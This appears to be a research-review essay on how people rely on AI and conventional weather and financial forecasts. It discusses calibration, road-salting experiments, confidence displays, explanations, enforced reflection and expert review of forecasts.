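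Some of this gap reflects uncertainty more than distrust. About 78% of respondents thought physics-based forecasts were accurate, compared with 45% for AI forecasts. But the Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* reports that around a fifth said they didn't know how accurate AI forecasts would be, while fewer than 1% said this of physics-based ones. Among those who gave an opinion, about 56% expected AI forecasts to be accurate and 79% thought physics-based ones were, which narrows the gap from 33 percentage points to about 23.

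Edward Pope, who led the research, calls the public's attitude "rational scepticism", because people have had decades to judge physics-based forecasts and little chance to judge AI ones. That seems fair. The survey can't show under-reliance, because respondents answered questions about forecasts they might receive in future and didn't have to accept or reject an actual one.

People may also care more about who issues a forecast than about how it was made. In the Met Office's May 2025 survey, 84% of the public said they trusted the organisation and 79% said they had acted on one of its forecasts. After its red warning for extreme heat in June 2026, 96% of people surveyed in the affected area said they knew about the warning, and 97% of those (about 93% of everyone surveyed there) said they had acted on it.

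The Met Office does not currently issue forecasts from AI models alone, but it has long used machine learning in its forecasting. Many people who say they lack confidence in AI forecasts have therefore probably acted on forecasts that machine learning helped to produce. Germany's weather service bases its warnings partly on the AI model AICON, so people there with the same doubts may be acting on warnings that AI helped to produce.

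Acting on such a warning is usually sensible, because most people have no better information and no practical way to check it. If the warning is wrong because a forecaster accepted bad guidance, the forecaster is the one who over-relied on AI. People who ignore a sound warning because it is labeled "AI" are under-relying on it.

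## Does stating a forecast's confidence improve decisions?

People who can't check a forecast can still use a good estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. A road crew told only "35°F tonight" has to guess the risk of ice. If it is also told "20% chance of 32°F or below", it can apply the cost-loss rule and salt if 20% is above its threshold. This helps only if the 20% is accurate and the crew knows its threshold.

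### Where the figure comes from

Weather services usually take probabilities from an ensemble of forecasts. If 10 of 50 forecasts put the overnight low at or below freezing, the raw probability of freezing is 20%. The forecasts are often too similar to one another, so many services correct the raw probability using past errors.

A forecaster with only one forecast can estimate its uncertainty from the errors of past forecasts. Suppose the forecast low is 35°F and past errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.6 degrees. The chance of 32°F or below is then 20%, and a range from about 30 to 40°F should contain the actual low 80% of the time. With the same forecast but twice the standard deviation, the chance of freezing rises to 34%. A less accurate forecast can therefore be a reason to salt roads more often.

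Many machine-learning systems produce a probability directly, such as a 70% chance that a borrower will repay. With a language model, a user can ask the model to state its confidence, a developer can read the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, or either can ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. These methods can give different results. Repeating the question can reveal wide variation, as it did when Choi and colleagues requested pension portfolios. But identical answers would show only that the model was consistent, since it can repeat the same mistake every time.

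The confidence a language model states also depends on how the user asks. Bini and colleagues told models to think like a rational investor and found that this changed their answers, partly by changing the confidence they assigned to each choice. Words such as "likely" are also a problem because people often interpret them very differently, as Bolton and Katok (2018) note in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, a study of how to present risk.

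### Checking it against a record

Suppose a service gives an 80% chance of rain on 100 days, and it rains on 60 of them. The stated probability was 20 percentage points too high. The Brier score measures the cost of such errors. For each day, it takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and squares it. The score is the average over all days, and lower is better:

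Stating 80%: 0.60 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.40 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.28

Stating 60%: 0.60 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.40 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point error. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If it rains on 60 of 100 days, a service that gives a 60% chance every day is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A second service that gives 90% on half the days and 30% on the other half is also perfectly calibrated if rain follows at those rates. Its Brier score is 0.15, better than the first service's 0.24, because it separates the days when rain is likely from the days when it isn't.

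A short record is weak evidence of whether a forecast's stated confidence is accurate. Even if an 80% chance of rain is correct for each of ten days, rain will fall on six or fewer of them about 12% of the time. A long record can also mislead, because a confidence figure that is right on average may be far too high in unfamiliar conditions.

### Students salting roads

Researchers at the University of Washington tested whether a well-calibrated probability improves decisions. The work appears in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012), and LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes three experiments in detail.

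In the main experiment, 304 students each managed a town's roads for 120 imaginary winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 a night. Not salting was free unless the temperature fell to 32°F or below, which brought a $6,000 penalty. The best policy was therefore to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%. Students saw a forecast, rated how far they trusted it, made their decision and then learned the actual temperature.

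Every student saw a forecast low, such as 35°F, and one group saw only that. Other groups also saw the probability of freezing ("20% chance"), the same figure as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"), or advice from a computer program on whether to salt. The program always followed the 17% rule, but students in this experiment did not know it. The forecasts were off by an average of 3.26°F on half the nights and 6.53°F on the other half.

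LeClerc measured how much more each student's decisions would cost, on average, than the best policy. He used the probability of freezing on each night, not the actual outcome, so lucky gambles did not count as good decisions. These are the results for students who saw the more accurate forecasts first:

| What students saw | Extra cost per night, smaller errors | Extra cost per night, larger errors | Average trust (1–5) |
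|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
| Temperature and probability | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| Temperature and frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |

Students who saw a probability or frequency made significantly better decisions and trusted the forecasts more than those who saw only the temperature. The advice made no significant difference, although anyone who always followed it would have had no extra cost.

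The probabilities helped most when the forecasts got worse. LeClerc compared 22 pairs of nights with the same forecast temperature but different typical errors. Salting was the right choice on all of them. When the errors grew, the salting rate rose from 64% to 72% among students given a probability or frequency, but fell from 63% to 58% among those without one. Those without one apparently reacted to bad forecasts by ignoring them, when they should have taken more care.

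Stating the uncertainty did less to protect trust. Students trusted forecasts more when they included a probability or frequency, but that trust still fell when the errors grew, and it did not fall significantly less than in the other groups. The benefit also depended on the order of the forecasts. The table covers the 150 of 284 students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Among the other 134, who saw the less accurate ones first, the format made no significant difference to decisions or trust. Their average trust rose from 2.02 to 2.36 when the forecasts improved, but stayed below the 2.86 that the first group gave the same forecasts. A service that starts publishing probabilities after a run of bad forecasts may therefore see little benefit at first.

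### A good number and the wrong threshold

Even the students with probabilities did worse than they would have by ignoring the forecasts and salting every night. That would have cost an extra $76 a night with the smaller errors and nothing extra with the larger ones, when the chance of freezing was always above 17%.

LeClerc attributes the students' risk-taking partly to people's general tendency to gamble when every option involves a loss. The payment rule may also have encouraged it. Students earned real money only if they finished with more than they would have had by salting every night, so they had to gamble to win anything, and they lost no real money if they finished with less. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the formats compare than of how much risk people take with their own money.

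Probabilities didn't always help. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw it as a percentage wrongly left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature. A 20% chance may have seemed too small to act on. When some of the students described their strategy afterwards, those who had seen percentages and mentioned a cut-off for salting put it at about 31% on average. Only two students in the experiment mentioned comparing the cost of salting with the penalty.

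A manager who waits for a 31% chance of freezing before salting will leave the road unsalted on a night with a 25% chance. That decision has an expected cost of $1,500, which is $500 more than salting. The manager makes this mistake despite understanding that freezing will follow one such forecast in four.

One remedy is to give people both the probability and the advice. In a later experiment, the average cost per night was $1,034 with advice and a percentage, $1,054 with advice and a frequency, and $1,121 with the temperature alone. LeClerc concludes that the combination preserves the advantages of both. But no group saw a probability without advice, so the experiment can't show how much the advice added. Students given both were also no more likely than the others to salt when the chance was just above 17%.

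### False alarms

The advice may have failed because it often seemed wrong. On the 60 nights with smaller errors, the program recommended salting 42 times, and the temperature stayed above freezing on 25 of those nights. On average, students followed the advice for only three nights before abandoning it. Each recommendation was right given the risk, but students who saw no probability could not know that.

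Roulston and Smith suggested that forecasters could win back people's attention by warning only at higher probabilities, which would reduce false alarms. LeClerc tested this with 388 students and analysed the results of 354. The penalty was $5,000, so the best policy was to salt when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. The program recommended salting at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group, and half the groups also saw the probability of freezing.

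| Program recommends salting at | Recommendations that were false alarms | Cost per night, advice alone | Cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) report an experiment on how students used weather advice. Among students given only advice, raising the advice threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to their decisions, their trust or how often they followed the advice. Adding the probability to the 20% advice significantly improved students' decisions and made them follow the advice more often. It also seemed to raise trust, though that result could have been due to chance. LeClerc and Joslyn conclude that very high and very low false-alarm rates both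 led to worse decisions.

The test of fewer false alarms was weak, because even the 40% threshold only lowered the false-alarm rate to 53%. The rate could hardly have gone much lower, since no night had more than a 51% chance of freezing. Weather services that can forecast an event with near certainty might gain more from a higher threshold.

Trust ratings would have been a poor guide to the best threshold. Across both formats, students rated the forecasts as most trustworthy when the program's threshold for recommending salting was 40%, which produced the fewest false alarms but the most missed freezes. Yet they followed that advice less than the advice at 20% or 30%. The group with the best result spent $991 a night, but would have spent $920 if it had always followed the program.

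### Other tests of the same idea

Bolton and Katok found a similar advantage for probabilities in a game that didn't involve weather. In their main study, 240 students at a US university played 100 rounds in which they could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. The cost was 25 tokens for some students and 75 for others. All of them knew that the loss would happen in about half the rounds, so with no further information, the best policy was to pay every time if the cost was 25 and never if it was 75.

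Some students also saw the exact probability for each round, a recommendation, or both. Which helped more depended on whether the new information was a reason to depart from the policy they would otherwise follow. When it was, students shown a probability made the better choice 88% of the time at the high cost and 94% at the low cost, compared with 62% and 68% for those shown a recommendation. When the usual policy was right, students shown a recommendation did slightly better, at 86% and 87% compared with 81% and 78%. Students shown both came close to the better result in each case.

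False alarms explain part of the difference. As students saw more forecasts turn out badly, they became less willing to make the unusual choice, especially when they saw only recommendations. Explaining how the researchers had calculated the recommendations did not make up for leaving out the probability. LeClerc also tried explaining his program's advice, but this had no effect on the cost of students' decisions.

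The students in this game did much better with probabilities than LeClerc's students did, probably because the task was easier. The probabilities ranged widely, so many were far from the threshold of 25% or 75%, whereas many of LeClerc's were close to the threshold of 17%. Probabilities help most when knowing the risk makes the right decision clear. People make more mistakes close to the threshold, but each mistake matters less.

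In *Communication of uncertainty in weather forecasts* (2012), Marimo, Kaplan and colleagues paid undergraduates at the University of Exeter for correctly choosing the most probable temperature outcome up to five days ahead. Students who had information about uncertainty made better decisions on average, and they answered faster when it came as a graph than as a table. The experiment tested how well they read a forecast, though, and LeClerc's results show that people can read a probability correctly and still act at the wrong threshold.

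All these experiments used students and small rewards. LeClerc, and Bolton and Katok, also made sure that the probabilities were correct, so their results show what people can do with correct probabilities but not what happens when the probabilities are wrong.

### Confidence in an AI's answer

A probability of ice is the chance of an event, whereas AI advice often comes with the system's estimate of the chance that its own answer is right. The user then has to decide whether to follow the advice. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict, with help from an AI, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Showing the AI's confidence helped participants adjust their trust to how likely it was to be right in each case, but it did not make their final decisions more accurate.

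This can happen because people who see a low confidence figure learn that an answer may be wrong, but not what a better answer would be. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on half its cases and 60% on the rest, or 75% overall. A user who sees accurate confidence figures might follow the AI on the first half and decide the rest alone. If the user is right on 75% of those harder cases, overall accuracy rises to 82.5%. If the user is right on only 55% of them, it falls to 72.5%. A fund manager who knows a company well may do better than the AI on the harder cases, but someone new to investing is more likely to do worse.

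Users also have trouble noticing when an AI's confidence figures are wrong. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy*, Li and colleagues (2024) found that people given wrong figures relied on the AI less appropriately and made worse decisions. Telling people how well calibrated the AI was helped them notice the problem, but they then trusted a badly calibrated AI so little that they rejected too much of its advice, and their decisions did not improve.

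A confidence interval can make advice more persuasive without helping people judge it. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 studies with 17,615 people, who predicted sports results, other people's survey answers or deaths from COVID-19. In all but one study, participants were more likely to choose an adviser's forecast over their own when it came with a confidence interval, though the difference was not always significant. It did not matter whether the interval was for 75% or 95%, which is reasonable because both can describe the same uncertainty. The effect also did not depend on the quality of the advice, so an interval could increase over-reliance on a bad adviser as easily as it reduces under-reliance on a good one.

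Some systems give a prediction set, a list of possible outcomes that contains the true one at a stated rate. The list might contain only "rain" when the forecast is clear-cut, and "rain, sleet or snow" when it is doubtful. Cresswell and colleagues tested such lists in a randomised trial, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024). Lists that grew and shrank with the model's uncertainty showed people which cases were hard, and people were more accurate with them than with fixed-length lists that contained the truth equally often.

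However, the stated rate is an average, so the lists may contain the correct outcome much less often in unfamiliar conditions. A short list would then give people false confidence when they most needed a warning.

A language model's written answer can mislead people about how certain the model is. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers more accurately. The questions had known answers, so the study is only indirect evidence about forecasts, where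 the model's internal confidence may itself be unreliable.

### How well calibrated are current AI forecasts?

Two large public comparisons of weather models provide little evidence on whether stating a forecast's confidence improves decisions, because they evaluate single forecasts. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts several days ahead are better treated as probabilities, but they left out ensembles because the extra data would have forced them to use a coarser grid. The first release of McGovern and colleagues' benchmark also scores single forecasts, but they plan to add measures for probabilities.

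Wessel and colleagues tested AI ensembles, but their finding that fewer heat records exceeded every forecast doesn't by itself show whether the forecasts were well calibrated. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 10% chance of a record on each of 100 days, and ten records follow. Anyone who looks only at those ten days may wrongly conclude that the forecasts were too cautious, because each gave a record just a 10% chance. A fair check also has to include the 90 days without a record.

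The AI ensembles' better scores for predicting whether a record would occur are stronger evidence. But these scores combine calibration with the ability to tell risky days from safe ones, so a user who wants to know whether events forecast at 30% happen 30% of the time needs a separate measure of calibration. A weather service should also check the probabilities it issues, after any statistical correction, for its own region and season.

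Calibration is harder to check in finance because outcomes move together. Suppose a language model gives 100 shares a 70% chance of rising next month. If the market falls, most of them will fall too, and the model will look badly overconfident even if its figures were reasonable. With a correlation of 0.2 between any two outcomes, those 100 forecasts provide about as much evidence as five independent ones. A developer who reports calibration over thousands of share forecasts from a single year may therefore have far less evidence than thousands of independent forecasts would provide. Testing the model on earlier years isn't a safe way to get more evidence, because it may have learned those outcomes in training.

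Direct evidence on whether confidence figures help investors is also thin. In the share-price experiment by Önkal and colleagues, both groups received a range along with the price forecast, so the researchers could not measure the range's effect. Choi and colleagues varied the pension portfolio that people saw, not a statement of confidence in it. Neither study can therefore show whether investors make better decisions when they see "60% chance of a gain" than when they see only "buy".

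*Anchors aweigh* (2026), which includes a survey experiment with experts and UK households, examines how central banks should communicate the uncertainty in their forecasts. It describes earlier evidence that communicating uncertainty has an immediate drawback, because the forecast then anchors people's expectations less firmly. Preparing people for inevitable mistakes could protect the bank's credibility later, but there is little direct evidence of this. In a 2024 review, Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, recommended that the Bank of England stop using fan charts, which show the range of possible outcomes as widening bands, but still emphasised the need to communicate uncertainty.

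### When a confidence figure helps

The road-salting results are the best reason to expect a benefit from stating confidence, but they came from probabilities that were correct for the nights in question. An AI weather model's average calibration over a whole year is a poor guide to how reliable its probabilities are in a rare ice storm. When there are too few similar cases to support a forecast, the honest course is to state a wider range or say that the figure is untested in such conditions.

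Users also need to know what event the figure refers to. A "70% confidence" label on a share recommendation could mean a 70% chance that the share will rise, that it will beat the market, or that the model would give the same answer again. Only the first two are forecasts, and they can lead to different trades. A developer can avoid this confusion by stating the event and the date, such as "70% chance that this share will be worth more on 31 December than today".

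Finally, the figure has to be relevant to a decision. McGovern and colleagues point out that an accurate forecast isn't automatically useful to someone whose choices it doesn't affect. LeClerc's students needed to know that a 17% chance was enough to justify salting, and most gave no sign that they had worked this out. A road authority can calculate the threshold before winter, when nobody is under pressure, and print it beside the forecast, for example "20% chance of freezing; salt at 17% or above".

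One reason to publish the probability as well as the advice is that people with different costs should act at different probabilities. If ice on a hospital's access road would do twenty times as much harm as salting costs, the crew should salt the road when the chance of ice reaches 5%. The threshold rises to 50% for a little-used car park where ice would do only twice as much harm as salting costs. On a night with a 20% chance of ice, the crew should salt the road but not the car park, so no single recommendation would be right for both.

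## Do explanations or enforced reflection reduce over-reliance?

A confidence figure shows how often a forecast is likely to be wrong, but not why. Explanations give the reasons behind a forecast, and developers hope that people will notice when those reasons are bad. For example, if an app forecasts lower profits because a company has lost a contract, an investor who knows that the company has renewed it can reject the forecast. Researchers have mostly tested this on tasks other than forecasting, so many of their results apply to weather and finance only by analogy.

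### Seeing how a model works

The test closest to a financial forecast comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In its four experiments, 3,800 people estimated what New York apartments had sold for, most of them with a model's help. The model added up a fixed value for each feature of an apartment, such as its floor area. Some people saw only the model's estimate, while others also saw the values behind it. The model used two features for some people and eight for others, but its estimates for typical apartments were the same.

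In the first experiment, people who saw how the two-feature model worked were best at predicting its estimates. But they followed their model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's estimates followed theirs. Everyone would have been more accurate on typical apartments if they had simply followed the model.

The researchers then showed participants a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued this apartment $700,000 above an otherwise identical one with one bathroom. People who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the inflated estimate less than people who couldn't. The result was the same in a second experiment with prices closer to the US average.

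Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. In their fourth experiment, they told some people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These people corrected the model more, and seeing its workings no longer made a significant difference. A weather service could give a similar warning when a storm is stronger than any in its model's training data. But the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual, whereas a weather service would have to detect unusual storms and could miss a kind that nobody had thought to look for.

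### Explanations that make wrong advice convincing

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations on 1,626 people who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered law-school admission questions. None of these tasks involved forecasting, but Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate. This avoided a flaw in earlier studies, where the AI was usually much more accurate, so anything that made people accept more of its advice improved their scores.

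On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the most influential words highlighted were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and law questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there.

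These effects can cancel out. Suppose that in a yes-or-no task, explanations make people accept right advice 2 percentage points more often and wrong advice 10 points more often. If the AI is right 84% of the time, people gain about 1.7 points of accuracy from the right advice and lose 1.6 from the wrong advice. If it is right 95% of the time, they gain 1.9 points and lose only 0.5. A developer who tested the explanations with the more accurate AI might call them a success, even though they made people worse at catching errors.

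### When checking is easier than guessing

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that many explanations failed to reduce over-reliance because they saved people too little work. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people may reasonably skip it and accept the AI's answer. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when it makes checking the answer much easier.

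They tested this with mazes, which are also far from forecasting. In the main experiment, an AI told 340 people which of four exits was correct, and was right 80% of the time. Half of them also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest ones, people who saw it followed wrong advice less often. In later experiments, people also over-relied less when the explanation was easier to check and when they earned more for a correct answer. Beck and colleagues found no such effect of pay, but they offered only a small bonus.

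Zhang's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, appears to contradict the maze result. In one experiment, 200 people used AI advice to guess someone's profession from a short biography. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer reduced over-reliance in easy cases, helped less as the cases became harder, and tended to increase over-reliance in the hardest cases.

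The two results are consistent if explanations help when people can check them without already knowing the answer. Anyone can see that a route through a wall is wrong, however large the maze. Highlighting shows which words the AI used, but a reader who doesn't know the person's profession can't tell whether the AI drew the right conclusion from them.

Most explanations of forecasts are hard to check, more like the biographies than the mazes. An investor who reads that a share will rise because "demand is strong" has nothing to check that claim against. But some parts of a forecast are easy to check. An app could link each profit figure to the page of the company filing it came from, which would help people catch the outdated and invented figures that Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk found in chatbots' share recommendations. A road forecast could show the current sensor reading beside the model's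 figure for the same time. These checks catch bad inputs, but a forecast can still be wrong when every input is right.

### Making people think first

Another approach is to change when people see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's answer. People had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to request it. The study compared these with two designs that showed the advice and an explanation immediately.

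The task was again not forecasting. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. The AI, which the researchers simulated, identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. These are the results for picking the ingredient:

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Enforced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
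| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Enforced reflection cut over-reliance by a quarter, but people without AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. For the full decision, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. The three reflection designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show which is best.

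Enforced reflection did not improve overall accuracy across the meals, probably because people also rejected more good advice. Judging from the averages, people's accuracy in picking the ingredient fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. If the effects stayed the same but the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, enforced reflection would lower overall accuracy by almost 4 percentage points. It could still be worthwhile when following a bad forecast does far more harm than rejecting a good one.

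Users rated the reflection designs as more complex than the simpler designs (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). Their ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system were also slightly lower, but not significantly. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people least liked the designs that best reduced over-reliance. Their main evidence is that people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong, a correlation that could partly reflect differences between people. The experiment also took only about 15 minutes, so it can't show how forecasters would feel about a 30-second delay on every shift.

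The apartment-price experiments offer some evidence that estimating first helps. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of all twelve apartments before they learned about the model. Those who later saw the model's workings were as good at correcting its large mistakes as those who didn't. However, everyone in this experiment estimated first, so the benefit appears only in comparison with the earlier experiments, which also differed in other ways.

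A pilot version of that experiment revealed a possible weakness in this safeguard. People gave a first estimate for each apartment just before seeing the model's estimate. Those who had seen how the two-feature model worked on earlier apartments gave first estimates closer to the model's, apparently because they had learned its rules. A forecaster who has used the same model for years might also come to estimate as it does, and their agreement with the model would then be weak evidence that it is right.

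In Choi and colleagues' pension experiment, participants also chose a portfolio before seeing one recommended by a language model, and most still moved towards the AI's portfolio. Since everyone chose first, the experiment can't show whether doing so made people rely on the AI less.

People may also become less careful over time. Zhang describes an experiment in which 47 people made 50 decisions about professions with AI help. Some made them all in one sitting, while others made five at a time with breaks of at least an hour. Both groups decided faster as they went on and followed more of the AI's wrong advice. Short breaks are therefore unlikely to keep a forecaster alert through a winter of using the same guidance.

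### Evidence before a recommendation

Zhang argues that much of the trouble comes from giving people a finished recommendation. They then have to work backwards from the answer to the evidence, as well as make the decision. The alternative is for the AI to help with each step of the decision and recommend an option only towards the end.

The idea comes mainly from interviews and design studies with airline pilots, who sometimes have to decide where to divert a flight. The pilots said they would not trust an AI blindly, but they didn't want to question every recommendation, because that would add to their work when they were busiest. They worried more about whether the AI could cope with unusual situations than about being unable to see how it worked.

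A weather office could apply this by showing forecasters the observations, the spread of the ensemble and the model's past errors in similar storms. Forecasters would then draft a warning before seeing the one the AI recommended. The software could also flag evidence against the draft, such as weather station readings that don't fit it. This design seems promising, but the pilot studies don't show that it would improve weather forecasts.

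Bansal and colleagues tested a simple form of such criticism. When the AI's confidence was low, one version of their system also highlighted the evidence for the opposite answer. People then agreed with the AI less often in doubtful cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Showing students the weather data had much the same effect in Short's second snowfall experiment, which, unlike Bansal's study, involved forecasts.

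### Chatbots that help people forecast

Forecasters can ask a chatbot for evidence, for criticism of their own estimate or for a finished forecast. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this on real forecasts. In November 2023, they asked people recruited online six questions about the end of December, including the closing value of a US transport share index and the dollar-rouble exchange rate. The analysis covered 991 people.

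Two groups used GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, without web access. The researchers told one group's assistant to follow the methods of unusually accurate human forecasters. They made the other group's assistant flawed by telling it to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened before. A control group used an older, weaker model with instructions not to make forecasts. Everyone had to send at least one message but could otherwise use the assistant as much as they liked.

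When the researchers asked the two assistants for forecasts directly, the flawed one was further from the truth on all six questions. It overestimated the number of migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean by 471%, compared with 20% for the good assistant. Yet its users did about as well as the good assistant's users. In the table, lower scores mean smaller errors, and the researchers scaled the errors so that they could compare different questions:

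| Assistant | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the bitcoin question | Error of the group's median forecast, without the bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Good | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Flawed | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The question about the bitcoin network's total computing power had a large effect on the results. Some participants seem to have confused computing power with bitcoin's price. Users of the flawed assistant gave much higher and more accurate answers than the others. Without this question, the good assistant's users did significantly better than the flawed assistant's users, who still did better than the control group. But the researchers decided to leave the question out only after seeing the data, so this result needs another test.

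Bad advice may have helped because a beginner can miss by far more than a flawed assistant does. If the true value is 500 million and someone would otherwise guess 40,000, an assistant's estimate of 800 million brings them much closer. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest another reason, that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think harder. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

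A flawed assistant can help individuals and still harm a group. With the bitcoin question excluded, the flawed assistant's users had a smaller average individual error than the control group, but their median forecast was worse. The assistant may have prevented wild guesses but pushed many people in the same wrong direction, so their errors no longer cancelled out. An investment team whose members all consult the same chatbot could have this problem. The evidence is weak, however, because the flawed assistant's group had the most accurate median when all six questions were included.

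The trial shows that a flawed assistant can be useful, but not that people relied on it sensibly. Participants did not have to give a first estimate, so we can't calculate how much weight they gave the advice. The control group also had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people forecast better with an assistant than with none. Takayanagi and colleagues' study of chatbot financial advisers is more worrying, because users seemed insensitive to the quality of the advice.

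Schoenegger and colleagues also warn that the value of combining people with AI may not last. They note that a human partner could improve a chess computer's play for about ten years from 1994, after which computers were much stronger than people. If AI forecasts follow the same course, a design that makes people reject more of them will do more harm as the forecasts improve.

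## Does mandatory expert review catch bad forecasts?

The designs discussed so far try to make the person using a forecast think harder about it. An organisation can instead require an expert to check each forecast before anyone issues it or acts on it. This review can catch some errors and still make the forecasts worse overall, because experts sometimes change good forecasts that they could have left alone.

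### Editing, approval and alerts

"Expert review" can refer to quite different jobs. An editor changes the model's output. At the Met Office, a team of experienced meteorologists called the Expert Weather Hub advises on such changes. An approver accepts or rejects a finished forecast, a job that may become more common as AI writes more of the text. The Met Office has tried out AI that drafts the shipping forecast, its bulletin for sailors. If such a system went into daily use, a forecaster might only have to approve its draft.

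Under an alert system, most forecasts go out unchecked, and the expert steps in only when software flags a problem or a hazard. Ramsdale's *Towards a Future Forecast Process* describes a future of this kind at the Met Office, where forecasters concentrate on highlighted hazards and spend less time producing routine forecasts.

Each job has its own weakness. Editors can add what they know, but they have many chances to make a good forecast worse. Approvers have to do extra work to stop a forecast, and Beck and colleagues found that extra work made people reject fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. Experts who rely on alerts never see a bad forecast that the software fails to flag, which leads to the errors of omission Skitka measured in her flight task.

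How developers train the alert software can make those omissions more likely. Ramsdale describes research that uses an archive of past severe weather warnings. Software that learns from such an archive may become good at flagging the weather forecasters already warn about, but poor at flagging what they tend to overlook.

### Good forecasts that a reviewer spoils

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 forecasts, of which 50 are bad. The reviewer catches and corrects 30 of the bad ones but spoils 48 of the 950 good ones by changing them. The review therefore raises the number of bad forecasts from 50 to 68, counting the 20 the reviewer missed and the 48 the reviewer spoiled.

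The review may still be worthwhile, because some errors cost more than others. It catches 30 errors and makes 48 wrong changes, so it pays only if a caught error saves more than 1.6 times (48/30) what a wrong change costs. If a caught error saves a road authority 4,000 and a wrong change costs it 1,000, the review saves 120,000 and loses 48,000. The net gain is 72,000 over 1,000 forecasts, so the authority should spend at most 72 per forecast on the reviewer's time.

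This reviewer catches 60% of the bad forecasts and spoils about 5% of the good ones. If the model improves until only 10 forecasts in 1,000 are bad, a reviewer with the same rates will catch 6 bad forecasts and spoil about 50 good ones. Review is then worthwhile only if catching a bad forecast prevents, on average, more than eight times the harm done by spoiling a good one. A review rule that made sense for an old model can therefore do harm with a better one, even if the reviewers are just as skilled.

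An alert system can improve these figures by sending the reviewer a batch with more bad forecasts in it. In the last column of the table, software flags 100 of the original 1,000 forecasts, including 40 of the 50 bad ones, and the reviewer treats them with the same skill as before:

| | No review | Review of all 1,000 | Review of 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad forecasts that remain | 50 | 20 | 26 |
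| Good forecasts wrongly changed | 0 | 48 | 3 |
| Total wrong forecasts | 50 | 68 | 29 |

The expert reads a tenth as many forecasts and more than halves the number of wrong ones. But this depends on how well the software picks out bad forecasts. If only 10 of the 100 it flagged were bad, the expert would catch 6 and spoil about 5 good ones, a net gain of about one. This could realistically happen in unfamiliar weather or markets, where the alert software may have as little relevant data to draw on as the forecasting model.

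### People, AI and the two together

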